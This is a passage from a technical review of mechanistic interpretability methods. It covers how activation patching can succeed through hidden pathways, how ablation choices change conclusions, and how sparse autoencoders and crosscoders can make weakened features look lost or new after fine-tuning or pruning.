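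| Activation | Norm | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 1.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 1.32 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

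Both patches switch the answer to class A, but on the first input the switch depends entirely on unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. A researcher who looked only at the answer would conclude that the patch had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising class A. Checking the norms would not reveal the problem, because 1.32 lies within the natural range.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where unit 3 is silent and the score is 0. They take this as confirmation that the patch worked only because it left the natural range. But the point is the average of the two class A activations, and the network doesn't assign it to class A. An average of natural activations isn't necessarily natural, so if a patch fails after this correction, the correction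 may be the cause.

A hidden pathway can also stay dormant until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the patched network still chooses class A in most contexts, but in a narrow range of others, the active third unit makes it choose a third class that it would never naturally choose there. Testing a patch in several contexts makes such effects easier to find, but no experiment can cover every context.

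### Distance does not identify the mechanism

A large distance is a reason to check whether divergence did harm, but isn't enough to show that it did. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested for harm by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Switching them off after an intervention showed whether the intervention's success had depended on them.

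The two tasks in the table are choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. Each score is the probability that a success dependent on a hidden pathway ranks above a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover the four models. A visible pathway drives at least one unit outside its natural range, while an in-range pathway keeps every unit within its range but combines their values in unusual ways.

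| Task and pathway | Distance from nearby natural activations | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun, visible | 0.21–0.43 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Pronoun, in-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Verb, visible | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Verb, in-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway usually kept activations closer to their natural values than those that succeeded through the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations is enough to change the answer through a hidden pathway, whereas the normal mechanism often requires a larger one.

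Their own test, clamping, checks the later layers instead. It limits each later unit to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This works well for visible pathways, partly because the test is designed to detect exactly the effect they have. Projecting the later activations onto directions typical of similar natural runs before clamping helps with many in-range pathways, but not reliably.

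In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their natural range. This is only partly reassuring because the same criterion, which detected 80% to 94% of the successes that used planted visible pathways, detected at most 2.6% of those that used planted in-range pathways.

Sorting flagged interventions by their effect on the output cannot replace such a test. *reward-lens* labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs. But a patch that acts through the network's normal mechanism should also have a large effect.

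### Training interventions to stay in range

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence with an extra training objective for DAS, the counterfactual latent loss. For each intervention, they average natural activations that have the values the intervention is supposed to produce. With this average written as t and the altered activation as ĥ, the loss is

½ ‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

They multiply the loss by a chosen weight and add it to the usual objective of producing the right answer. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of this weight reduced earth mover's distance without reducing accuracy.

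They also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the directions carrying the chosen variables, using artificial data with ten classes. Training with this loss alone reduced the distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes not used in training. Across 30 training runs, those with greater divergence tended to have lower accuracy on new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. But the runs used three different combinations of objectives, so divergence may not be the only cause.

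The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways may still be active even when divergence falls. The loss may also introduce shrinkage, because its target is an average of several activations and has less variance than the individual activations. Pulling altered activations strongly towards that average could make them too uniform.

Liu and Chen penalized unusual activations in later layers of GPT-2. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on those pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. But when they barred DAS from the directions the model normally uses, over 90% of its remaining successes still came through hidden pathways. The penalty did make these false successes less common, reducing the restricted DAS's success rate from 34.5% to 66% of inputs, depending on the type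 of pathway, to between 17% and 41%.

### Choosing a value for a missing component

Ablation raises the same problem, because a network has no natural activation for a missing component. The researcher has to choose a replacement, and each choice moves the activation by a different amount. The table shows the average squared change for one unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both in general and when μ is 10 and σ is 2.

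| Ablation | Replacement | Average squared change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | μ² + σ² | 104 |
| Mean | the unit's average | σ² | 4 |
| Resample | its value on another random input | 2σ² | 8 |
| Optimal | the constant a that does least damage | σ² + (μ − a)² | at least 4 |

If a unit's mean activation μ is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same. Otherwise, zero can be far outside the unit's natural range. The mean can also be unnatural. For example, a unit that is always near −1 or 1 may have a mean near 0, a value it never takes. Resampling always gives a value the unit does take, but that value may be inconsistent with the network's other activations, for example if it indicates French in the middle of an English text.

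*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete all the information the component carried about the input, so any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation uses gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage.

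On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from using zero as the replacement value.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with the constant that least harms performance on a task, even if the component never takes that value naturally. Because the constant is fitted to one task, it may be a poor replacement on another. The method gives a lower bound on the component's importance for the task used in fitting.

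### When the choice changes the conclusion

The choice of ablation method can change which components seem important. As a reference, Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same prompt with different names. The resulting ranking of components correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean ablation and resampling, and only 0.59 with that from zero ablation.

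The choice of ablation method can also change how well a circuit, a small set of connections that is supposed to perform a task, appears to work. Li and Janson tested a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand by ablating everything outside it. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, a search found circuits no larger than the original with 84% to 85% less error. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly reports that zero ablation requires a larger circuit than mean ablation to keep performance high.

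No single ablation method does the least damage in every case. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zero and mean ablation with peak ablation, which sets each unit to its most common value. After they ablated half the attention units in Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. With 90% of the units ablated in RoBERTa, the order was reversed, with accuracy at 6.4% for peak, 10.5% for mean and 11.2% for zero ablation. Resampling usually did much more damage, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, so they may have been unnatural too.

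Other conclusions hold under either ablation method. Li and Subramani removed the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most for a task. With one of their two selection methods, removing another task's components lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. They used zero ablation for this result and report that their conclusions also hold with mean ablation.

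Zero and mean ablation can agree because they are nearly the same intervention, as in the grammar study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues. They ablated the units selected for each phenomenon with both methods and correlated the resulting losses of accuracy. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Their mean ablation set all the selected units to the same value, the average activation over every unit and layer, rather than setting each unit to its own average. This value was almost zero in the five models with near-perfect agreement, but often far from zero in GPT-2, where the results depended much more on the choice of method.

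The comparison with random units also changed:

| Ablation | Accuracy lost, selected units | Accuracy lost, random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The selected units still matter more than random ones, but the gap shrinks by about two thirds. Most of the extra damage from random units probably occurred in Gemma and GPT-2, because in the other five models the replacement value hardly changed. Replacing each unit's activation with its own average would be a fairer test of whether setting activations to zero caused the original effect.

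### When rescaling brings activations back into range

If an intervention only shrinks activations, variance matching undoes the departure from normal. The researcher can then repeat the distance checks on the rescaled activations. If these activations match the natural baseline, the departure was mostly a change in size and mean. If they don't, the departure also involves the activations' directions or the combinations of values within them.

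Rescaling an activation back into the natural range can also weaken the change that the intervention was meant to test. In the disc example, multiplying the patched point (r, r) by 0.71 moves it to the edge of the disc, but its first coordinate becomes 0.71r instead of the r that the patch was supposed to transfer.

The hidden pathway in the three-unit example stays active after rescaling. If the patched activation is scaled up from a norm of 1.32 to 1.41, the norm of both class A activations, unit 3's output rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Unit 3 has no bias, so multiplying its inputs by a positive number can't turn it off. Checking that a layer's norm or variance is normal therefore can't rule out a hidden pathway.

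When natural activations lie along a curve, rescaling a steered activation helps only if it returns the activation to the curve. Suppose the natural activations form a circle around the origin, and steering moves one in a straight line towards another that is a quarter of the way round. Halfway there, its norm is 0.71 times the radius, and multiplying by 1.41 returns it to the circle. If the two activations are on opposite sides of the circle, the halfway point is the origin, which rescaling cannot move. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) avoids this by fitting a curved surface to the natural activations and steering along it. How close the steered activations stay to the natural range then depends on how well the surface fits.

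## Features that seem to appear or vanish

Claims that fine-tuning created a feature, or that pruning removed one, are often based on sparse autoencoders, which set most of their latents to exactly zero for any given input. A feature that has only weakened can therefore drop to zero and appear to have vanished.

The autoencoder consists of an encoder, which computes one number f for each latent, and a decoder, which adds up the latents' directions d in those proportions:

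fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + bⱼ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, e is a latent's encoder weights and the b terms are biases. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, which usually has many more latents than the layer has units. They interpret each latent by reading the inputs that activate it.

### How an L1 penalty shrinks features

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. The common L1 penalty is proportional to the size of each latent's contribution. Suppose a feature has strength a in the activation and a latent reproduces it with strength d. The loss and its best solution are

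loss = (a − d)² + λd

d = max(0, a − λ/2)

The penalty subtracts λ/2 from each feature's strength and sets any strength below λ/2 to 0. If λ is 0.6, a feature of strength 1.0 becomes 0.7 and a feature of strength 0.2 becomes 0.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced gated sparse autoencoders in 2024, measured this shrinkage with the relative reconstruction bias:

γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of ⟨x̂, x⟩

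Dividing the reconstructions by γ gives the best fit to the original activations, so a γ of 1 means no overall shrinkage. For the feature that fell from 1.0 to 0.7, γ is 0.7. A feature reconstructed as zero adds nothing to either average if its direction is at right angles to the others, so γ can't show which features the penalty has eliminated.

### Why a shared feature can look new

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, apply the same idea to two models at once. The encoder reads both models' activations and computes a single f for each latent, but the latent has a separate direction for each model. If the direction for the original (base) model has length zero and the direction for the chat-tuned model doesn't, the latent seems to represent something that chat tuning added. The usual score is the relative norm difference:

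Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A latent's Δ is 0.5 when its base and chat directions are equally long. When the chat direction is longer, Δ equals 1 minus half the ratio of base norm to chat norm. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls latents with a Δ between 0.4 and 0.6 shared and those with a Δ of at least 0.9 chat-only, so a chat-only latent's base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

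A crosscoder's L1 penalty, f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), shortens each direction separately. The table shows the result for a feature whose strength is 1.0 in the chat model and varies in the base model, again with λ = 0.6 and with f fixed at 1. The chat direction's length is 0.7 in every row.

| Strength in base model | Δ without shrinkage | Learned length of base direction | Learned Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
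| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the feature looks entirely new although the base model already had it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

This happens because the penalty adds the two norms. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' concatenated activations would instead penalise √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), which shrinks both directions by the same factor. Strengths of 0.2 and 1.0 would become 0.14 and 0.71, and Δ would still be 0.90.

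### One concept, two latents

A shared feature can also look new when the crosscoder represents it with a different latent in each model. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models and an activation of 2. One shared latent adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the L1 penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The training loss therefore does not favor the shared latent.

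Decoupling has a greater advantage when the two models use the concept in overlapping but different contexts. An accurate dictionary would then need three latents: one for contexts where both models use the concept, one for contexts where only the base model does, and one for contexts where only the chat model does. A decoupled dictionary achieves the same loss with two latents, but the one labelled chat-only is also active in many contexts where the base model uses the concept.

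In an L1 crosscoder for the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. The two models therefore seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different inputs.

BatchTopK training replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of n inputs, it ranks all values of f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) and keeps the nk largest. This limit creates no direct pressure to shorten the base direction. It also favours one shared latent over two separate ones, because two would take up two of the nk places.

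The limit also creates a bias, toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is chosen over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. A BatchTopK crosscoder could therefore miss features that really are new. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model, but this produced more decoupled latents without increasing the number of genuinely chat-specific ones.

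### Latent scaling

To check whether a supposedly new feature was already present, Minder and colleagues measure how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. They find the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h(x)‖²

where h(x) is the activation to be explained and the sum runs over inputs. The solution is

β = Σ f(x) ⟨d_chat, h(x)⟩ / (‖d_chat‖² Σ f(x)²)

They compute β for each model and take the ratio:

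ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Intermediate values are ambiguous. If f is always 0 or 1 and the direction has length 1, β equals the concept's strength when present, multiplied by the probability that it is present when the latent is active. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model always has the feature at half strength, which is a change of size, or that it has the feature at full strength half the time, which is a change in how the model arranges inputs.

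Two other ratios use the same formula with different targets. The reconstruction ratio replaces h(x) with each model's reconstruction. It is high when other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model, which indicates decoupling. The error ratio uses what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, and it is high when the feature has shrunk completely.

The error must be the activation minus the decoder bias and the contributions of every latent except the one under test. If that latent's contribution were also subtracted, a latent that reconstructed the chat model perfectly would leave nothing in the chat error, and the ratio's denominator would be almost zero. The paper's glossary defines the error as a difference between the two models, but its appendix on latent scaling uses the leave-one-out version.

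The table applies both ratios to a feature with strength 1.0 in the chat model, which an L1 crosscoder reconstructs as 0.7.

| Situation | Strength in base model | Reconstruction ratio | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuinely new | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Decoupling | 1.0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| One shared latent | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

For complete shrinkage, the error ratio recovers the true ratio of strengths. The ratios don't separate the two problems perfectly, because the decoupled feature also has an error ratio above zero. Its base-only latent reconstructs only 0.7 of the feature and leaves 0.3 in the error.

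Minder and colleagues classify a latent as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. A feature present in the base model at 15% of its strength in the chat model would pass, so "chat-specific" doesn't always mean absent from the base model.

### L1 and BatchTopK compared

The main experiment used activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and crosscoders with 73,728 latents, about 100 active at a time. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents classified as chat-only, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134. Minder and colleagues then trained crosscoders on four more model pairs. The table gives the number of latents that seemed exclusive to the fine-tuned model and the percentage that latent scaling showed to be false (those with a ratio above 0.6).

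| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Between half and nearly all of the L1 crosscoders' apparent discoveries were therefore artefacts. BatchTopK had no false positives in the last two rows because none of its latents were labelled exclusive, so those rows are weaker evidence in its favour than the low rates for the chat models.

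Labelling fewer latents does not fully explain BatchTopK's advantage. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in each Gemma chat crosscoder, 301 from BatchTopK and 13 from L1 had both ratios below 0.2. Raising the limit to 0.4 gave 979 and 201.

An L1 crosscoder that other researchers trained on the same Gemma models showed similar problems, so they weren't specific to one training run. The L1 artefacts also tended to involve frequently active latents. In the Gemma chat crosscoder, a latent's error ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often it was active.

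### Do the new latents explain the chat model's behaviour?

Minder and colleagues also tested whether adding the supposedly new latents to the base model's activations brings them closer to the chat model's:

h_S(x) = h_base(x) + sum of f(x) d_chat over the latents in S

They passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from its normal output on 512 conversations. Using all latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The two crosscoders did about equally well, so they contained similar information about the difference between the models.

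The researchers ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by Δ and added either the top or the bottom half. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half reduced the early divergence by 50%, and the bottom half by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that reduced the divergence nearly as much as BatchTopK's top half.

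The test penalises artefacts because they add more of a concept the base model already has. If the base model has a concept at strength 1.0, adding a chat-only latent for it at 0.7 raises it to 1.7, more than the chat model has. Poor performance therefore suggests that a latent duplicates something in the base model, but it doesn't show that the concept is unimportant to the chat model. The two halves may also add vectors of very different norms, so part of the gap could come from the size of the change.

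The dictionaries also miss much of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error worked slightly better than using all the latents. About 40% of BatchTopK's chat-only latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark who is speaking. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the latents.

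### Larger norms after chat tuning

Minder and colleagues report in a footnote to the same paper that activations had larger norms in the chat model, which shifted the distribution of Δ for shared latents towards the chat side. They conclude that chat tuning amplifies representations that both models have.

Amplification can make features look more specific to the chat model. Suppose chat tuning multiplies every feature by 1.2 and changes nothing else. A feature of strength 1.0 in the base model then has strength 1.2 in the chat model, and its Δ of 0.58 is within the shared range. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.6 subtracts 0.3 from each strength, leaving 0.7 and 0.9. Δ rises to 0.61, and the latent no longer counts as shared. A feature of strength 0.28 in the base model has strength 0.34 in the chat model, so the same penalty reduces it to zero only in the base model.

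Scaling both models' activations to the same overall norm before training would prevent this, but it wouldn't correct amplification that differs between features. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a concept learned in chat tuning from an old one that now responds to different inputs, a limitation Minder and colleagues acknowledge in their method.

### What a fixed threshold does to weaker activations

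Studies of pruning and fine-tuning often use the original model's dictionary to encode the altered model's activations. The effect of shrinkage on the result depends on how the autoencoder selects active latents.

JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when its value is below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A JumpReLU latent can switch off when the activations merely shrink, like the detector for French texts described earlier. An ordinary ReLU with a negative bias has a similar cutoff. TopK keeps the k largest values for each input. If the biases are zero, uniform shrinkage preserves the order of the values, so the same latents stay active at lower strength. BatchTopK selects the largest values during training but uses a fixed threshold afterwards, so it can also lose weakened features.

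Retraining the dictionary on the altered model avoids an outdated threshold, but retraining may produce different latents even if the model hasn't changed, because the same activations can have many sparse decompositions that are about equally good.

### Feature survival after pruning

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained separate dictionaries for three language models before and after pruning. They compared magnitude pruning with Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest products. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction in the dictionary from before pruning and a direction in the one from after pruning were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

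| Model | Sparsity | Survival with Wanda | Survival with magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 0.839 | 0.732 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 0.669 | 0.521 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60% | 0.173 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 0.794 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 0.711 | 0.511 |

They used TopK autoencoders and standardised the activations to mean zero and variance one before encoding them. Uniform shrinkage is therefore unlikely to explain the lost features, provided they recalculated the mean and variance for each pruned model.

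Pruned models that kept more features didn't always predict better. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved more features but raised perplexity from 64 to 822, while magnitude pruning raised it only to 333. In Gemma 2, perplexity was 2,359 after magnitude pruning and 489 after Wanda, so the large gap in feature survival there is between networks that were equally sparse but very unequally damaged.

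The main difficulty is that retraining a dictionary can change its features even when the model stays the same. When Borobia and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same model with different random seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched. They treat this as a noise floor and argue that the 50% to 80% of features that survive pruning are far above it. But the pruning comparisons apparently used the same seed before and after. Starting from the same random directions may itself make two dictionaries similar, so the survival rates could be too high. Retraining on the unpruned model with the same seed but the data in a different order would show how many features match without pruning.

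A shared seed might also explain the paper's most surprising result, that rarely active features survive better than common ones. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features are more vulnerable because they depend on weights that many features share. But training may also have changed the rare latents less, because a latent's direction is updated mainly on inputs where the latent is active. Rare latents would then stay closer to the same starting point in both dictionaries. Checking how far each latent had moved from its initial direction would help distinguish the two explanations.

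Survival also didn't predict how much a feature mattered. The researchers removed the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time, and the average effect on the model's output was similar for both groups.

In another test, dictionaries trained on the unpruned models were applied to the pruned models without retraining. For Gemma 3 at 50% sparsity, the share of unexplained variance rose from 0.011 to 0.024 with Wanda and to 0.077 with magnitude pruning. The average number of active latents fell from 11.4 to 11.0 with Wanda but to 4.5 with magnitude pruning. Such a drop could occur because shrinkage pushes latents below a fixed threshold or because the activations change direction. Rescaling the pruned model's activations before encoding them would show how many latents return.

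The low unexplained shares are also weak evidence of how well the original dictionary reconstructs most of Gemma 3's units. The researchers' own dictionary for the unpruned model, trained on standardised activations, left 0.367 of the variance unexplained despite having more active latents. A likely reason is that a few very large units account for most of the variance in the raw activations, and the original dictionary reconstructs those units well.

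### Perturbation energy

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, offer a theory of when an existing dictionary still works after pruning. Suppose pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, and the layer's input is x_in. The perturbation energy is the average squared change in the layer's output:

ε² = average of ‖ΔW x_in‖² = Σ λᵢ ‖ΔW vᵢ‖²

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the principal directions of the layer's inputs, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the average squared sizes of the inputs along them. A weight change therefore incurs a larger penalty if it affects directions in which the inputs are large.

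If the autoencoder's output never moves more than L times as far as its input, their bound simplifies to

root-mean-square error after pruning ≤ root-mean-square error before + (1 + L) ε

The formula also explains why pruning methods differ. Suppose a weight of 0.1 has an input with an average square of 100, and a weight of 0.5 has an input with an average square of 1. The average squared change in the output is 0.01 × 100 = 1 if the smaller weight is deleted, but only 0.25 if the larger one is. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, while Wanda deletes the larger one.

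Wanda ignores correlations between inputs. In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, if both have mean zero, Wanda's rule estimates the error from deleting both weights as 2, but the true error is 3.8 if the inputs reinforce each other and 0.2 if they nearly cancel. SparseGPT, a third pruning method, accounts for these correlations, so it should come closest to minimising ε².

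Gupte and colleagues tested the theory on four language models with their original dictionaries. The table gives averages over all layers of Gemma 2 2B at 50% sparsity. The bias-removal score measures how well deleting latents for an irrelevant property, such as gender, stops a classifier from relying on it. The selectivity score measures whether deleting a concept's latents affects probes for that concept without affecting other probes. Higher values are better in every row.

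| Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Prediction score (KL) | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Bias removal | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Selectivity | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Magnitude pruning did the most damage, as predicted. It reduced selectivity by about 70% but hardly changed the prediction score, so a dictionary can still reconstruct activations well when its latents are no longer useful for interventions. Wanda matched or outperformed SparseGPT in every row, although SparseGPT was expected to do better.

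Perturbation energy also failed to predict which layers would be harmed most. The middle layers had the lowest energy from their own pruning but the worst results. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to changes accumulated from earlier layers. The formula leaves out these changes because it assumes each layer still receives its original input.

The bound also doesn't apply to autoencoders that use JumpReLU, such as the Gemma dictionaries. A tiny change in the input can move a latent across its threshold and make the output jump, so no finite L exists.

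Even where the bound holds, ε² is an average squared distance, so, like Euclidean distance, it can't distinguish shrinkage from structural change. Gupte and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and left retraining to future work. Encoding rescaled activations first would take less compute than retraining, and would show how much of the damage comes from a change in size that a single multiplier can undo.

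### Fine-tuning through a frozen dictionary

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used a frozen dictionary of 262,144 latents to study fine-tuning. He trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. He then measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after training, and did the same for the latents, at layer 7 (early in the network) and layer 22 (late).

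| Task | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: latents | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning barely changes the activations but substantially changes their features. However, a cosine of 0.96 allows a perpendicular change about 28% as long as the activation, which isn't negligible. He also argues that, because the dictionary is frozen, any change in the latents reflects a real change in the representation.

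These dictionaries use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold, so shrinkage alone can switch latents off. Suppose an input has ten active latents, each with a value of 1.0, and that five have a threshold of 0.9 and five a threshold of 0.5. Shrinking every value to 0.85 switches off the first five. The cosine between the old and new latents is then √(5/10) = 0.71, about the same as the layer 22 results for mathematics and refusal, although the cosine between the activations would be 1 if the biases were negligible. This doesn't show that shrinkage caused the measured drop, but comparing cosines can't exclude that explanation, whereas rescaling the fine-tuned activations before encoding them could.

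To identify the altered features, Chopra took the differences between the activations before and after fine-tuning, subtracted their average, and found the principal directions of what remained. He moved the original activations along each direction by one standard deviation of the differences and counted how many latents switched on or off. He then further analyzed the directions that switched unusually many latents.

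The pushes were longest along the directions with the most variance. For the inference task at layer 7, one direction accounted for 78.7% of the variance, so the push along it was at least 1.9 times as long as any other. That push might switch more latents just because it is longer. Using pushes of equal length along every direction, and along covariance-matched random directions, would test this. Subtracting the average difference also removes any mean shift, which carried much of the content in the study of narrow fine-tuning.

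Chopra reports that refusal training was the only task to affect more features at layer 7 than at layer 22 (30 versus 10). These totals appear to reflect the method, because Chopra lists the ten most frequently switched features for each selected direction, and selected three directions at layer 7 but only one at layer 22. The totals for the other tasks are also exactly ten times the number of directions. The latent similarities in the table, however, indicate that refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

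### Separating a weakened feature from a lost one

A researcher who finds that a latent has gone silent can test the possible causes in order:

1. Rescale the altered activations to the original mean and overall variance, and encode them again with the original dictionary. If the latent returns, the shift in the mean or the overall shrinkage had silenced it.
2. If it stays silent, read its value before the threshold. Check whether this value still separates the inputs on which the latent used to be active from the others. If it does, the feature may only have weakened relative to the rest of the activation.
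3. Add covariance-matched random changes of the same norm to the original activations, and count how many latents go silent.
4. If the study retrains the dictionary, train several on the unaltered model as well, and count how often the feature is missing from those.

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.8, and its value falls from 1.0 to 0.5 on the inputs that used to activate it and from 0.1 to 0.05 on all others. If the whole layer has shrunk by half, rescaling it restores the latent. If only this feature has weakened, rescaling the layer barely helps, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 separates the inputs as well as before. Likewise, when a latent seems to have appeared, checking its value in the original model before the threshold is applied can reveal that the feature was already present but too weak to activate the latent.

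## Whether the change serves the task

A network can lose features that its task doesn't need, or keep every feature and use them wrongly. To find out whether a change matters to the task, researchers measure how well the activations separate the task's classes, train probes on the activations, or test a circuit whose function they already know.

### Separation between classes

In the four-point example, deleting the unused axis lowered the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, and shrinking the class axis raised it. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) gives the general definitions. The within-class covariance Σ_W describes how activations vary around their own class average, and the between-class covariance Σ_B describes how the class averages vary around the overall average. With C classes, two common summaries are

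trace ratio = tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_B)

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

The trace, tr, adds up the variances in all directions. The † marks a pseudo-inverse, which excludes from NC1 every direction in which the class averages don't differ. Scaling all activations by c multiplies both covariances by c², and this factor cancels in both measures.

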